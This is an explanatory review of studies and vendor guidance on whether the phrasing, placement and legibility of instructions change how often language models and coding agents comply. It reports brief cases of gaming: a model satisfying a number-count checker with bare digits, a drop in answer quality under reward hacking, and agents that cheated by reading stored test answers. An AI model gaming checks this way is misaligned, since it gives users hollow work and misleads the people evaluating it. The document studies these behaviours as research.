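# How the wording, placement and readability of instructions affect whether language models follow them

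## Instructions to language models and how obedience is measured

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots and coding assistants run on such models, and people instruct them in ordinary language, for example to answer in French, stay under 200 words, or never touch the customer database. Models often follow such instructions, but not always, and no error message appears when they don't. People who write instructions have therefore adopted habits meant to make models more likely to comply. Many put the prohibitions first and state them bluntly. Some compress their text into abbreviations and symbols that other people can hardly read.

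### How a model turns instructions into an answer

All the text a model receives before it answers is its prompt. Software first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are short words, fragments of longer words, and punctuation marks. The model then computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, the software picks one and appends it, and the model runs again on the longer text. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these steps:

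P(answer | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

The model conditions on a rule as it does on any other text in the prompt, and the rule works only to the extent that it shifts the probabilities of the next token. A rule that forbids a word has to keep that word's probability low at every step of the answer.

Earlier text influences later text through attention. For each position, the model assigns the tokens so far weights that add up to one, and mixes in information from those tokens in proportion to their weights. It does this many times in parallel and over many layers. A longer prompt divides the weight among more tokens, but training can teach a model to weight a rule heavily wherever it appears, so we can't tell from the mechanism alone whether position matters.

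A model trained only on web text continues whatever text it is given, so it may follow a question with more questions. Developers therefore train it further on instructions paired with good answers, a step called instruction tuning. They usually then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A model's obedience comes largely from these later stages, which each developer runs differently.

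### Where an instruction can sit

The operator of a product writes the system prompt, which sets rules for the whole conversation, and the user writes messages. Both reach the model as one stream of tokens, with special markers showing where each part begins and ends. For example, *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (Purpura, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a template in which the system part holds the writing task and a list of rules, and the user part holds only the product to write about.

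Coding agents, which edit files and run commands on their own, receive instructions from more places. The software around the model, called the harness, assembles the prompt and runs the tools. At the start of each session it usually loads a context file, a text file of project rules such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. It also supplies tool descriptions, which explain what each tool does, and skills, which are instructions for a particular job that load only when the job comes up. *OctoBench* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 217 coding tasks whose rules come from all of these sources and from saved notes and reminders that the harness inserts.

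A file's location does not always show where its text appears in the prompt. According to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and the Claude Code harness, Claude Code sends CLAUDE.md as a user message after the system prompt, so the file's first line comes well after the first line the model receives. The company also describes the file as context, not enforced configuration. Anthropic's *Give Claude context* suggests listing hard constraints there, such as a ban on writing to the production database from tests. But a developer who needs a guarantee has to use a hook, a script that the harness runs at a fixed point regardless of what the model does.

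### Three claims and one rule

The two habits rest on three claims, and any of them could be true while the others are false.

1. Models follow a prohibition more often when it stands early in the prompt.
2. Models follow a rule more often when it is a plain prohibition ("never do X") than when it is a requirement, which says what the output must contain or do.
3. Models comply more often with some text that people cannot easily read, and the gain is worth the loss of readability.

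The third claim is partly factual and partly a judgment about tradeoffs. The first two are purely factual, but people often treat them as one when editing instructions. For example, a customer-service chatbot might have the rule "Ask for the order number before you promise a refund."

| Change | The rule afterwards | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Move it | The same sentence, as the first line instead of the last | Position |
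| Negate it | "Never promise a refund without asking for the order number." | Phrasing |
| Add a condition | "If a customer wants a refund, ask for the order number first." | Phrasing, and a test the model must apply |
| Add a reason | "Ask for the order number before you promise a refund, because we cannot trace an order without it." | Length and content |
| Abbreviate it | "refund ⇒ order# 1st" | Readability, length, and some lost meaning |

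An operator whose chatbot keeps skipping the question might move the rule to the top, begin it with NEVER and cut it to five words, all in one edit. If compliance then improves, nobody can tell which change caused it. A rule never to skip the question is also worded as a prohibition but requires the model to do something, while "never reveal another customer's address" only requires it to refrain. A result for the first kind of rule may not hold for the second.

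Controlled experiments change one feature of an instruction and hold the rest fixed. In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026) wrote one coding rule in four styles (direct, with a reason, with a condition, and as a prohibition) and always placed it on the last line of the context file. They tested only one sentence per style and acknowledge that a difference might come from the sentence rather than the style.

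### Checking by program

Studies of obedience report a compliance rate, the share of cases in which the model followed a stated rule. The usual way to decide each case goes back to IFEval, a test that Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*. They picked 25 kinds of rule that a short program can check, such as a minimum word count, a required keyword or a ban on commas, and wrote 541 prompts containing one or more of them. Such a program can wrongly fail an answer over a trivial detail. For example, if a rule requires a certain closing sentence and the model puts that sentence in bold, the formatting marks prevent an exact match. IFEval therefore has a strict score and a loose one, which also accepts an answer that passes after the program removes the formatting, the first line or the last line. The loose score counts some real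 failures as passes, because removing a line can bring an overlong answer under its limit.

Checkers also contain ordinary mistakes. Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, changed 8% of their verdicts after a pilot audit. In a later comparison with about 500 human labels, 18 of 19 checkers agreed fully with people and one agreed 80% of the time. For rules that no simple program can check, researchers often use another model as judge, but results vary between judges. Across the three judges Ding and colleagues used, Claude Opus 4.5 kept every rule in 26% to 31% of tasks.

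A popular test also loses value as developers train for it. By 2025 some models with only two billion parameters, very small by current standards, scored above 80% on IFEval. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced 58 new kinds of rule in the same style, and leading models of the time scored below 50% on them. Those models had learned the familiar rules better than the general skill of following instructions. The paper also reports training with checkers' results as the reward, which raised one small model from 82.4 to 92.2 on IFEval and from 28.9 to 45.9 on the new test.

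That training also lowers the quality of the answers, which the compliance rate does not measure. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) repeated it on five model configurations in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*. Average compliance rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, but answer quality, rated from 1 to 10 by a judge model, fell from 4.5 to 3.0. The problem also appears in leading commercial models. When a rule required exactly five numbers, DeepSeek V4 Pro replaced a good explanation with little more than the digits 0 to 4, and the checker gave it full marks. A new wording might likewise raise compliance by making the answers worse, and only a study that also scores answer quality can rule that out.

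### One rule at a time, or all of them

Suppose a system prompt contains seven rules, a model follows each of them 90% of the time, and failures on different rules are independent. The chance that it follows all seven is 0.9^7, or about 48%. The same behaviour therefore scores 90% under rule-level scoring and 48% under all-rules scoring. If the model followed each rule 95% of the time, it would follow all seven about 70% of the time. To follow all seven 90% of the time, it would have to follow each rule about 98.5% of the time.

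Published results show the same gap. On IFEval, GPT-4 followed 83.6% of individual rules and satisfied every rule in 76.9% of prompts. The difference is modest because IFEval prompts contain only one or two rules on average. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 15 models with up to twelve rules at a time. With eight rules, the models followed 40.7% of individual rules but satisfied all eight in only 5.7% of prompts. *SWE-IF* (2025) reports that on coding tasks with three or more instructions, most advanced models satisfied all of them less than half the time.

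This multiplication, however, works only within one model, and only if that model's failures are independent. Vasileva's figures are averages over very different models, and 0.407 to the eighth power is below 0.1%, far less than the reported 5.7%. If one model follows each rule 90% of the time and another never follows any, their average is 45% per rule, but they satisfy all eight rules in about 22% of prompts on average, with every success coming from the first model.

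Vasileva found that failures on different rules are nearly independent. Within each model, the typical correlation between failures on two rules was about 0.07, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means that the two always fail together. The exceptions were mostly pairs of rules that depend on the same feature, such as the number of sentences. Anand and Chattaraj found more conflict. About 12% of the rule pairs that a model could have satisfied together failed jointly more often than their separate failure rates predict. For example, no answer in their test had both exactly five bullet points and a section headed "Assumptions". The two studies used different rules, and many of Anand and Chattaraj's dictate the layout of the whole answer, where conflicts are likely. Independence is a reasonable first assumption for a mixed list of rules, unless the rules constrain the same part of the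 output.

Failures can also be concentrated in some tasks, leaving others with few or none. On OctoBench, which has about 33 checks per task, models passed 80% to 86% of individual checks and completed 10% to 28% of tasks without a violation. If the best model's failures had been independent and equally likely on every check, it would have completed fewer than 1% of tasks without a violation.

Studies do not name these scores consistently. On IFEval, "prompt-level" accuracy is the share of prompts in which the model followed every rule. Purpura and colleagues use almost the same name for the average share of rules followed, which is a much easier standard.

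### Functions, sessions and baselines

Agents raise a similar problem, because one rule may apply many times in a session. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, told Claude Code to put a marker comment in every function, or named block of code, that it wrote or changed. He scored each of the 16,050 functions separately, across 1,650 sessions. Tsuchida and colleagues used nearly the same rule but counted a session as compliant only if every function carried the marker. An agent that writes 16 functions and marks 15 scores 94% by McMillan's method and zero by theirs. If an agent marked each function 95% of the time, independently, only 44% of its 16-function sessions would count as compliant. Neither method is wrong, but the two studies' percentages are not directly comparable.

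McMillan also ran sessions without the rule. In the main set, none of 524 functions carried the marker, so every marker elsewhere was a response to the instruction. This baseline is even more important for prohibitions, because a model may comply without being told to. A model writing about solar power, for example, will seldom use the word "telephone", so compliance with a rule against that word will be high whether or not the rule has any effect.

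### Why results do not travel well

Models differ in their tuning, and harnesses differ in how they build the prompt. Claude Opus 4.5 kept every rule in 40% of OctoBench tasks under one harness, 28% under another and 20% under a third, though the mix of tasks differed. Model rankings can also change with the type of task and the wording of the rules. In Anand and Chattaraj's tests with twenty rules at once, GPT-5-mini ranked last of three models on advice tasks but ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash on coding tasks. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) reversed up to 24% of pairwise rankings by rewording a single rule. A finding about one model in one harness is evidence about models in general only when it recurs across several developers' systems.

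A result's age limits its usefulness in the same way. The two models in the original IFEval study, GPT-4 and PaLM 2 S, came before developers made checker-based rewards part of training and before context files became standard for coding agents. Findings from before 2025 explain where the methods and much of the folklore come from, but they are poor evidence of how a current model will respond to a rule.

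## What guidance and real instruction files do with prohibitions

Model developers now advise against many blunt prohibitions, which is the best evidence that people often write them. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide*, older prompts often use ALWAYS, NEVER, "must" and "only" to control a model. Anthropic found the same habit in transcripts of its own use of Claude Code, which staff member Thariq Shihipar describes in *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026). Single requests contained conflicting rules such as "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments", because the system prompt, the skills and the user had each supplied some.

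Neither company gives a count or reports how often prohibitions appear at the start of a prompt. There is therefore better evidence that people commonly word prohibitions bluntly than that they commonly place them early.

### Why the prohibitions went in

Anthropic wrote strong rules mainly to prevent the worst outcomes. When it first released Claude Code, it wanted to be sure the model would not do things like delete files, so it wrote rules that it knew would sometimes be wrong. For example, the system prompt told the model to write no code comments by default and never to write long comment blocks. This was bad advice for very complex code and for users who wanted documentation, but older models often wrote incorrect comments, so Anthropic accepted the tradeoff.

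A blanket ban of this kind is useful as long as the harm it prevents outweighs the good it blocks. As models improve, they do less harm without the ban, and eventually it does more harm than good, even if every model obeys it perfectly. Much of the current advice to delete prohibitions is based on this argument, which is about whether a rule is worth having, not whether models follow it.

For Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic removed more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt and measured no loss on its coding evaluations. It replaced the ban on comments with an instruction to match the comment density, naming and idiom of the surrounding code. These models can therefore code well with far fewer rules, but the result doesn't show that the old prohibitions had failed, because Anthropic deleted many kinds of text at once and reported coding performance, not compliance.

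### Commands to do, commands not to do, and capitals

Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers the company's models from Claude Haiku 4.5 to Claude Fable 5.2, advises telling Claude what to do instead of what not to do. For example, instead of banning markdown, the markup that produces headings and bold text, Anthropic suggests asking for "smoothly flowing prose paragraphs". A flowing paragraph can still contain bold text, which may be why the longer sample prompt that follows contains a request for prose and then several bans.

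Both companies' sample prompts regularly depart from their advice.

| Source | Advice | Wording in the same guide's sample prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, general guide | Say what to do instead of what not to do | "DO NOT use ordered lists", with two exceptions |
| Anthropic, general guide | Soften "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool" | "you MUST read the file before answering" |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 guide | Keep absolute words for rules with no exceptions | "You must always start with an intermediary update" |

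Some of these cases are defensible. OpenAI allows absolute words for safety rules, required output fields and actions that should never happen. For matters of judgment, such as when to search again, it recommends decision rules that state the conditions for acting. A company that wants an update before every long task may regard that as a requirement without exceptions. Still, the people who write this guidance continue to use prohibitions and capitals in their own samples.

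Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* has the same mixture. In it, Anthropic claims that one short instruction to be brief works as well as a list of every wordy habit to avoid. Yet the sample prompt against unrequested code changes has four sentences that begin with "Don't" and one that begins with "Avoid". Anthropic also tells developers to define what the model should not do, because it occasionally takes unrequested actions, such as drafting an email.

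The advice on capitals makes sense only if emphasis works. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 respond more to the system prompt than earlier models did. Emphatic text that got earlier models to use a tool might make these models use it too often, so the company suggests a plain "Use this tool when...". This warning is about complying too much with a requirement. A model that applied a prohibition too widely would avoid things the writer meant to allow, but Anthropic gives no example of that.

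Another of the guide's examples recommends giving the reason for a prohibition. Anthropic rates "NEVER use ellipses" as less effective than a version explaining that a text-to-speech engine will read the answer aloud and cannot pronounce ellipses. The preferred version still contains the word "never", in lower case, so the example is not advice against prohibitions. Anthropic argues that the model can generalize from a reason, for instance to other symbols that an engine can't pronounce. The company gives no compliance rates for the two versions, which also differ in length and capitalization.

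In one case, Anthropic even recommends listing banned phrases. Developers used to prevent filler openings by writing the first words of the model's answer themselves. Newer Claude models don't accept this at the end of a conversation, so Anthropic suggests telling the model to respond directly and not to start with phrases like "Here is..." or "Based on...". It adds that a program can remove any such phrases that still appear.

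Written instructions can also fail altogether. In Anthropic's tests, telling Claude Fable 5.2 to answer without deliberating did not stop it from thinking when its effort setting, which controls how much work the model does, was medium or higher. Anthropic recommends lowering the setting instead.

### Advice on position

None of these guides recommends putting prohibitions first. The most definite advice on order comes from Anthropic, which recommends placing long documents near the top of the prompt, above the question and the instructions, when the prompt includes more than about 20,000 tokens of material. Anthropic states that this improves performance on all its models. The instructions then come late in the prompt, although a writer could still put the prohibitions first among them.

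OpenAI suggests an order for complex prompts: role, personality, goal, success criteria, constraints, output, and rules for when to stop. The constraints, which include safety and policy limits, come fifth. OpenAI presents this order as a starting point and gives no evidence that it affects compliance.

Anthropic says its older models sometimes needed repeated instructions and could be more likely to follow instructions at the end of the context window (the text a model can take in at once) than at the start. Claude Code's system prompt therefore repeated some instructions from the tool descriptions. Anthropic says it could delete the repeats for the newer models and keep the instructions only in the tool descriptions. But for Claude Fable 5.1 in long agent sessions, the general guide still recommends a reminder after every round of tool results to run independent tool calls in parallel.

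The advice varies by model, and pages from the same company sometimes conflict. OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* recommends more explicit instructions about how to do a task for GPT models, and names GPT-5.5 as a strong default. But OpenAI's guide to GPT-5.5 warns that detailed instructions about process can add noise and make answers mechanical. Anthropic tells developers to assume that a technique described for a specific model was measured only on that model. For example, it advises removing its long formatting prompt on Claude Fable 5.1, because that model already formats less than earlier ones and might leave out structure that an answer needs.

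Anthropic's sample prompt on children's medicines also has different wordings for different models, and the company asks developers to copy the one for their model exactly. Some versions begin by limiting the rules to medicine for a child. In another, that limit follows a paragraph about checking the product's label. Anthropic evidently thinks such details matter, but it doesn't publish tests that show which details matter for which model.

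### Prohibitions in published system prompts

Anthropic publishes the core system prompts of its Claude consumer apps, but not that of Claude Code. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) compared the prompts for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. The new prohibitions he quotes describe Claude in the third person, as in "Claude does not reproduce song lyrics". The requirements he quotes do too, as in "Claude keeps responses focused, brief, and concise", so the descriptive form is not specific to prohibitions in that prompt.

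The song lyrics rule is also much longer than a bare "never", and it requires Claude to do more than refrain from copying. It covers partial quotations and lines that a user pastes in one at a time. After one refusal, Claude is to keep refusing narrower or reworded versions of the request and offer a description or analysis of the work instead. Lyrics and poems first published before 1929 are exempt, so Claude also has to check the date.

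The same prompt bans the words *genuinely*, *honestly* and *straightforward*. It states that Claude "avoids saying" them because they make it seem disingenuous. Willison doesn't report whether the ban works.

Elsewhere Anthropic uses commands. One sentence of Claude Code's old rule on comments began with "Never". In the general guide, a block for agents that handle money has a sentence beginning "Never initiate, send or release a payment", while the medicine prompts on the same page describe what "Claude doesn't" do. The tasks also differ, so these examples cannot show whether commands or descriptions work better. Anthropic notes that the payment block enforces nothing, and tells developers to have a person approve every call to a tool that can move money.

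Published prompts are poor evidence about how an instruction's position affects compliance, partly because developers can have other reasons for the order. The only line in the Fable 5.1 prompt that contains the current date is near the end. Willison points out that this makes sense for caching, in which a provider reuses its computation for an unchanged opening. The published text is also incomplete. When Willison asked Fable 5.1 about a tool for ending abusive conversations, its reply described instructions that are not in the published prompt and indicated that blocks for individual features follow the core text. A rule near the end of the published version may therefore be far from the end of the prompt the model receives.

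### Context files and whether agents obey them

Developers outside the AI companies mostly write their standing rules in context files. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) summarizes earlier surveys of these files. The largest, by Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues, covered 2,300 files. About 70% described implementation details and 62% gave commands for building and running the software, but only 14.5% mentioned security. Mohsenimofidi and colleagues examined 466 projects and found that the files had no established structure and that developers expressed their instructions in very different ways. Figures on topics don't show how many rules are prohibitions or where in the file they appear.

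Gloaguen and colleagues at ETH Zurich tested whether context files help agents fix reported software problems. Files written by a language model slightly lowered the success rate, while files written by developers slightly raised it, and costs rose by about 20%. The files did change how agents worked, since agents used a tool far more often when the file named it.

Voria and colleagues studied whether agents follow individual instructions in context files. They matched 621 versions of these files with 6,541 commits (saved sets of changes) by GitHub Copilot, Claude Code and OpenAI Codex in 268 public projects. A language model extracted 14,902 candidate instructions and judged 6,552 of them explicit, actionable and possible to check from the changed files. "Run the linter" can't be checked this way, because the files don't show whether the agent ran that checking program.

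For each remaining instruction, another model wrote ten checking scripts and ten pairs of artificial commits. In each pair, one commit obeyed the instruction and the other broke it. The researchers accepted a script if it classified at least two pairs correctly and its results largely matched those of another script. This produced 4,123 scripts, of which 2,053 applied to at least one real commit.

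The average compliance rate was 59.8%, but few instructions had a rate near the average. Agents followed 54.4% of the instructions in every relevant commit, 37.3% in none, and only 8.3% in some but not all. Small samples partly explain this split, since the median instruction had three relevant commits and a quarter had only one. But among instructions with at least five relevant commits, 86.2% still had a rate of 0% or 100%. If agents followed an instruction 60% of the time, independently in each of five commits, all five results would be the same only about 9% of the time (0.6^5 + 0.4^5 = 0.088).

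Faulty measurement could explain part of the split too. In a manual check, 67 of 94 accepted scripts (71.3%) tested what the instruction required. The most common error was to treat an example in the context file as a literal requirement. A script that requires one particular filename may fail every commit, even if the agent always obeyed the rule. The scripts could also overstate compliance, because 62.3% of the accepted ones reported compliance when they found nothing relevant to check. The researchers filtered out commits with the wrong types of file, but some of these empty passes probably remained. The scripts also examined whole files, not just the agent's changes, so an old violation could count against the agent repeatedly.

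The finding is still useful to anyone who maintains such a file, because if agents always follow some rules and never follow others, checking a few rules gives little information about the rest. It is weaker evidence that the files cause compliance. Voria and colleagues had no sessions without the instructions, so they could not tell how often an agent would have done the same thing anyway. They also did not compare prohibitions with requirements, or rules near the top of a file with rules near the bottom.

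Voria and colleagues advise stating one concrete behaviour per rule, using the imperative, and avoiding qualifiers such as "when appropriate". They did not test whether models follow imperative rules more often than other rules, so their advice on phrasing is a reasonable inference and not a measured result. Anthropic's new approach is nearly the opposite, because it leaves more decisions to the model's judgment. The disagreement is partly about purpose, since a concrete rule is easier to check, whereas a general one can handle cases that its writer did not foresee.

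### A list of banned praise

Two case reports address the habits more directly. Such reports can show that a prompt failed in a particular system and that a revised prompt did better, but not how common the failure is or, if the writer changed several things at once, which change helped.

The first comes from *Designing an AI Agent That Does Not Tutor* (Cho, 2026). Cho, a community college physics teacher, built an agent that questions students about Newton's laws to find out whether they understand their own correct answers. The agent asks for a prediction and an explanation, then changes one feature of the situation and asks again. It must not reveal whether an answer was right, because a student who is told "Nice reasoning!" has no reason to reconsider.

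Cho first gave the agent a list of praise phrases that it must never use, but praise increased. Cho suggests that the model copied the style of the phrases it was shown. He replaced the list with the principle that nobody should be able to tell from the agent's reply whether the student had been right, and added a small set of permitted opening phrases. In eight sessions then designed to elicit praise, none of the agent's 16 replies contained any.

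The report doesn't say how often the agent gave praise before the list was added or while it was in use, so the size of the increase is unknown. The test of the new prompt is also small. Even if the 16 replies were independent, there would be about a one in twenty chance of seeing no praise in them if the true rate were 17%. Cho wrote the scripts for the simulated students himself, the same family of models played both the students and the agent, and no real student had used the agent.

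The successful revision also changed three things at once. It removed the banned phrases, stated the desired property, and limited how a reply could begin. The permitted openings may account for much of the improvement, because praise usually comes at the start of a reply and the agent now had something else to put there. The case therefore supports replacing a list of banned phrases with a description of the desired output and some acceptable wording. It doesn't show that the description alone would have been enough, or that prohibitions generally backfire.

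Another failure in the same project fits Cho's explanation. The prompt included a single example, about two buses in outer space, to show how to construct a question. The agent then repeatedly brought up space scenarios in unrelated conversations. The example didn't forbid anything, yet its content seems to have carried over into the output in much the same way. If so, the list may have caused problems simply by naming the phrases.

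With the revised prompt, the agent still sometimes offered unsolicited empathy, and some other faults returned after Cho had fixed them. He concluded that there is a limit to what prompt rules can control, and that stricter control might require a different model or a program that filters the output.

### An override that worked after a rewrite and a move

In the second case, a prompt contradicted itself. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system in which language models repeatedly rewrite an agent's prompt to improve its test scores. Some agents had cheated by finding stored answers on the test computer, so Wahi removed their file tools. One prompt still had a section that opened with an emphatic instruction to read a reference file before doing anything else. In four test cases, the agent kept trying to read the file until time ran out.

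The system first added a plainly worded override at the end of that section, telling the agent not to call file tools when they were unavailable. Two of the four cases then passed, and two still timed out. The system next moved the override above the original instruction and rewrote it to begin with "Superseding priority override, apply before any tool call" and to state that it applied regardless of any earlier instruction to retrieve files. All four cases then passed.

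Wahi concludes that position helps determine which of two conflicting instructions an agent follows. He says the agent read the old instruction first, began the tool call and never reached the override. That can't be literally right, because a model receives the whole prompt before it produces its first token. The old instruction could still have had more influence for another reason, such as its emphatic wording or its place at the start of the section.

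Wahi describes the two overrides as nearly identical in content, but besides claiming priority, the second also applied when the input was a self-contained excerpt, forbade retries, and told the agent to analyze the supplied text. Any of these additions might have fixed the last two cases. Chance might also have contributed, since Wahi ran each test only once and used a single family of models. Rerunning an unchanged set of tests usually changed the result by at most one case, so a gain of two is suggestive but not strong evidence.

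The case shows that adding a correction below an old rule can fail, and that editing or deleting the old rule may be safer. To separate the effect of position from that of wording, Wahi would have needed at least two more versions of the prompt, one with the original override at the top and one with the rewritten override at the bottom, and would have needed to run all four repeatedly.

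## What happens inside a model told not to use a word

Cho's list of banned praise phrases, which seemed to produce more praise, fits a popular explanation that prohibitions fail because naming a thing makes a model produce it. Liang (2025) gives a typical version in *The Pink Elephant Problem*. People told not to think of a pink elephant must first think of one, and a model trained on human language may behave similarly. Liang's evidence that prohibitions fail consists of Reddit posts, which he acknowledges are anecdotes. In one, a user complains that Claude Code kept making duplicate files despite a rule never to do so.

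The analogy comes from a 1987 psychology study in which Daniel Wegner and colleagues showed that trying to suppress a thought, such as that of a white bear, can make it more prominent. In a language model, a forbidden word almost certainly leaves some trace, because the model processes it along with the rest of the prompt. But a prohibition backfires only if it makes the word more likely to appear in the answer than it would be with no rule.

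### Traces of the forbidden word

Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether a forbidden concept leaves a trace inside a model and whether that trace affects the answer. They gave a model a task, such as describing an arctic environment, and added a request to include a white bear, an instruction not to mention one, or nothing. They then trained probes, simple classifiers that estimate whether a concept is present from a model's activations (the numbers it computes internally). In three models with seven to eight billion parameters, the probes generally detected a requested concept most strongly, a forbidden one somewhat less, and an unmentioned one far less. A prohibition that described the animal without naming it also left a trace.

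The answers, however, did not show backfiring. Llama 3.1 8B mentioned the concept in 48.3% of answers when asked to, in 10% when the prompt left it out, and in none when the prompt forbade it. Ramnauth and Scassellati excluded answers that contained the forbidden concept from their analyses of suppression, which may partly explain the zero. They did find that answers drifted slightly toward related subjects. For example, models told not to mention self-harm often wrote about crisis management and psychiatric care.

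Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern in Anthropic's models. Lindsey told them to write out a given sentence while thinking, or not thinking, about an unrelated word such as "aquariums". All the models represented the word less strongly when told not to think about it, but most still represented it more strongly than words the prompt had never mentioned. This trace faded by the final layer, where it could have affected the output, in Claude Opus 4.1 but not in the older Claude 3 models. This shows that a newer model can represent a word internally without the representation affecting its output, although the experiment didn't forbid the models to write the word.

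Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) make the strongest claim that prohibiting a word backfires, in *Don't Think of the White Bear*. They wrote "do not mention" followed by a word, added up to 1,024 tokens of other text, and measured the probability that the word would come next. In eight of nine open models (all but OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b), the word was more likely soon after the prohibition than after the longest stretches of text.

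The main comparison is between a recent prohibition and a distant one, and both name the forbidden word. Language models tend to repeat words they have just seen, so a neutral mention of the word might have had the same effect. Several of the nine models, such as GPT-2 Small, had no instruction tuning, so they had never learned to obey a prohibition.

Mann and colleagues also disabled attention heads in Llama 3 8B one at a time. About 27% of the heads raised the forbidden word's probability and 30% lowered it. A prohibition can therefore activate opposing processes, and the outcome depends on which are stronger.

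### Semantic pressure

In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) compared banning a word with giving no rule. Rana wrote 2,500 prompts that call for a one-word answer, covering idioms, facts, common sense and more open-ended material. In one, the model has to complete the idiom "By the ___" under the rule "Do not use the word 'book' in your answer." Rana collected 16 answers to each prompt, 40,000 in all, from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with seven billion parameters.

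Rana's main variable is semantic pressure, the probability that the model would produce the forbidden word if nothing forbade it. Because a model can write the same word in several ways, Rana added up the probabilities of its variants, which differ in capitals, spaces and punctuation:

P0 = sum of P(variant | prompt without the rule)

If "Paris" had a probability of 0.80, "paris" 0.04 and "Paris." 0.06, for example, P0 would be 0.90. Rana then fitted a curve to the share of answers that broke the rule:

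P(violation) = σ(−2.95 + 2.76 × P0), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. For a word the model was unlikely to use and one it was very likely to use, the curve gives:

| Semantic pressure | Inside the brackets | Predicted violations |
|---|---|---|
| P0 = 0.1 | −2.95 + 0.276 = −2.674 | about 6% |
| P0 = 0.9 | −2.95 + 2.484 = −0.466 | about 39% |

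In the actual samples, violations rose from 5% at low pressure to 44% at high pressure. The slope is well established for this model (95% confidence interval 2.53 to 3.01).

According to these figures, the prohibition usually works. Without it, a word with a P0 of 0.9 would appear about 90% of the time, so the prohibition prevents more than half of its uses. For a word with a P0 of 0.1, it lowers the rate from about 10% to 6%. Below a P0 of about 0.06, the curve predicts more violations than there would be uses without the rule, but this isn't evidence that the rule backfires, because a curve of this shape can't reach zero there.

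The high-pressure figures probably overstate how often a model would break an ordinary ban on a word, because in many of those prompts the forbidden word is the only correct answer. A model asked for the chemical symbol for gold but forbidden to write "Au" must either break the rule or fail the task. When the ban is on an overused adjective, the model has plenty of other words to use.

Semantic pressure is also the baseline for a word ban, because it shows how often the model would have avoided the word without being told to. A similar pressure may make models less likely to follow coding rules that go against their defaults, but Rana tested only words.

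### Suppression that fails to take hold

Rana measured suppression as the drop in the forbidden word's probability when the rule is added. At high pressure, the drop averaged 0.90 when the model followed the rule and 0.19 when it broke it.

Some gap is inevitable because the software draws the answer from these probabilities, so a word that keeps a high probability will appear more often. The size of the gap is more informative, because it shows that the rule removed nearly all of the word's probability in some cases and little of it in others. If the rule had cut every high-pressure word to a probability of about 0.4, suppression would have been about the same in successes and failures.

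Failures are also concentrated among high-pressure prompts, so ignoring pressure partly means comparing hard prompts with easy ones. When Rana compared prompts of similar pressure, the rule still lowered the word's probability by 0.63 less in failures than in successes. In failures at low pressure, the rule raised the word's probability.

Rana used the logit lens to find where successes and failures diverge. This method treats the model's state after each layer as if it were the final one and calculates the resulting next-word probabilities. He also calculated how much each part of the model added to the forbidden word's score. Successes and failures diverged in layers 22 to 27, the last six of the model's 28. In those layers, the feed-forward networks, which process each position in the text separately, raised the forbidden word's score more in failures than in successes, and attention lowered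 it less.

These measurements alone can't show that the late layers cause the outcome. Rana therefore used activation patching, which works as follows:

1. Run the model on the prompt with the rule and again without it, and save the activations.
2. Replace one layer's activations in one run with those from the other.
3. Let the model finish, and measure how the forbidden word's probability changes.

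Rana found that the late layers carry the rule's effect in both directions. But his patches replaced a layer's whole state, including everything that earlier layers had passed on, so they can't show whether the effect begins in the late layers.

### The priming hypothesis and its test

Priming here means that mentioning a word in a prohibition makes the model more likely to produce it. In the first version of the paper, from January 2026, Rana concluded that priming caused most failures. Rana classified a failure as priming if either the model gave more attention to the forbidden word than to the words that negated it, or the rule raised the forbidden word's probability. Of 504 failures, 441 (87.5%) met this definition. Rana called naming the word the primary risk factor and suggested alternatives such as "Do not mention any cities" in place of "Do not say Paris", but had not tested them.

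That count did not include successes. A sign that appears in most failures explains them only if it is less common when the model obeys. The current version, from November 2026, makes this comparison for each sign:

| Sign of priming | Share of failures | Share of successes |
|---|---|---|
| More attention to the forbidden word than to the negation | 90% | 93% |
| The rule raises the forbidden word's probability | 27% | 13% |

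The attention pattern is slightly more common when the model avoids the forbidden word, so it can't explain the failures. This is not surprising, since a model can't avoid the word without using information about which word is forbidden.

The increase in probability is about twice as common in failures as in successes, so priming probably contributes to some failures, but the increase is a poor predictor for any single answer. If 200 of 1,000 answers broke the rule, the rule would have raised the word's probability in about 54 of those failures and about 104 of the 800 successes. Most answers with an increase would therefore comply. An increase can also be too small to matter, such as from 0.1% to 0.2%.

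In the other 73% of failures, the rule did not raise the word's probability. Rana now describes most failures as suppression that never takes hold in the final layers. The paper is still subtitled *Why Negative Constraints Backfire*, but anyone who cites it to show that naming a word usually causes a model to use that word is relying on the January conclusion.

The account of the mechanism also changed. In January, Rana reported that attention in the last layer pushed against the forbidden word more strongly in failures than in successes, but the current version reports the opposite. One of the January examples was also impossible. The rule had supposedly lowered the probability of "Real", Brazil's currency, by 0.92 to 0.82, so it would have started at 1.74, and a probability can't exceed 1.

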